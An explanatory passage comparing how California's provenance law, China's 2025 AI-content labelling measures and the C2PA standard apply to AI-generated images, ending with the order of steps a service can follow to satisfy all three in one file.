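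C2PA's records can hold all the fields California requires, but its AI-disclosure assertion requires only the type of model. A developer that fills in only the minimum would therefore comply with the standard but not the law. The unique identifier doesn't name the user, but a provider that keeps its logs could use it to trace a picture back to an account.

From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and forbid them from knowingly removing it. Sites that host models may not knowingly offer a generator that lacks the required disclosures. This is difficult for our developer's open-weight model because the code that adds the label usually sits outside the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

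China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. Providers of AI generation services must add visible or audible labels in many cases, and must write a field into the file's metadata that contains an AI-generated marker, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. Platforms must check for that field and label content that has it. If the field is missing, they must look for other signs of AI generation and label suspected content as possibly AI-generated.

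China's rules don't require a signature on the metadata, so anyone with a metadata editor can delete the field or write a false one. The rules rely instead on regulators, who can punish providers and platforms that fail in their duties. This approach is easy to adopt, but the label can't prove to a sceptical outsider which company made a picture.

A service that sells pictures in all three places can meet the rules with one file if it does the steps in the right order. It must first add any visible label and the watermark, because both change the pixels. Then it writes the Chinese metadata field, and finally it hashes the file and signs the C2PA record. If it adds the field after signing, the file may no longer match its hash, in which case viewers will report a genuine picture as altered.
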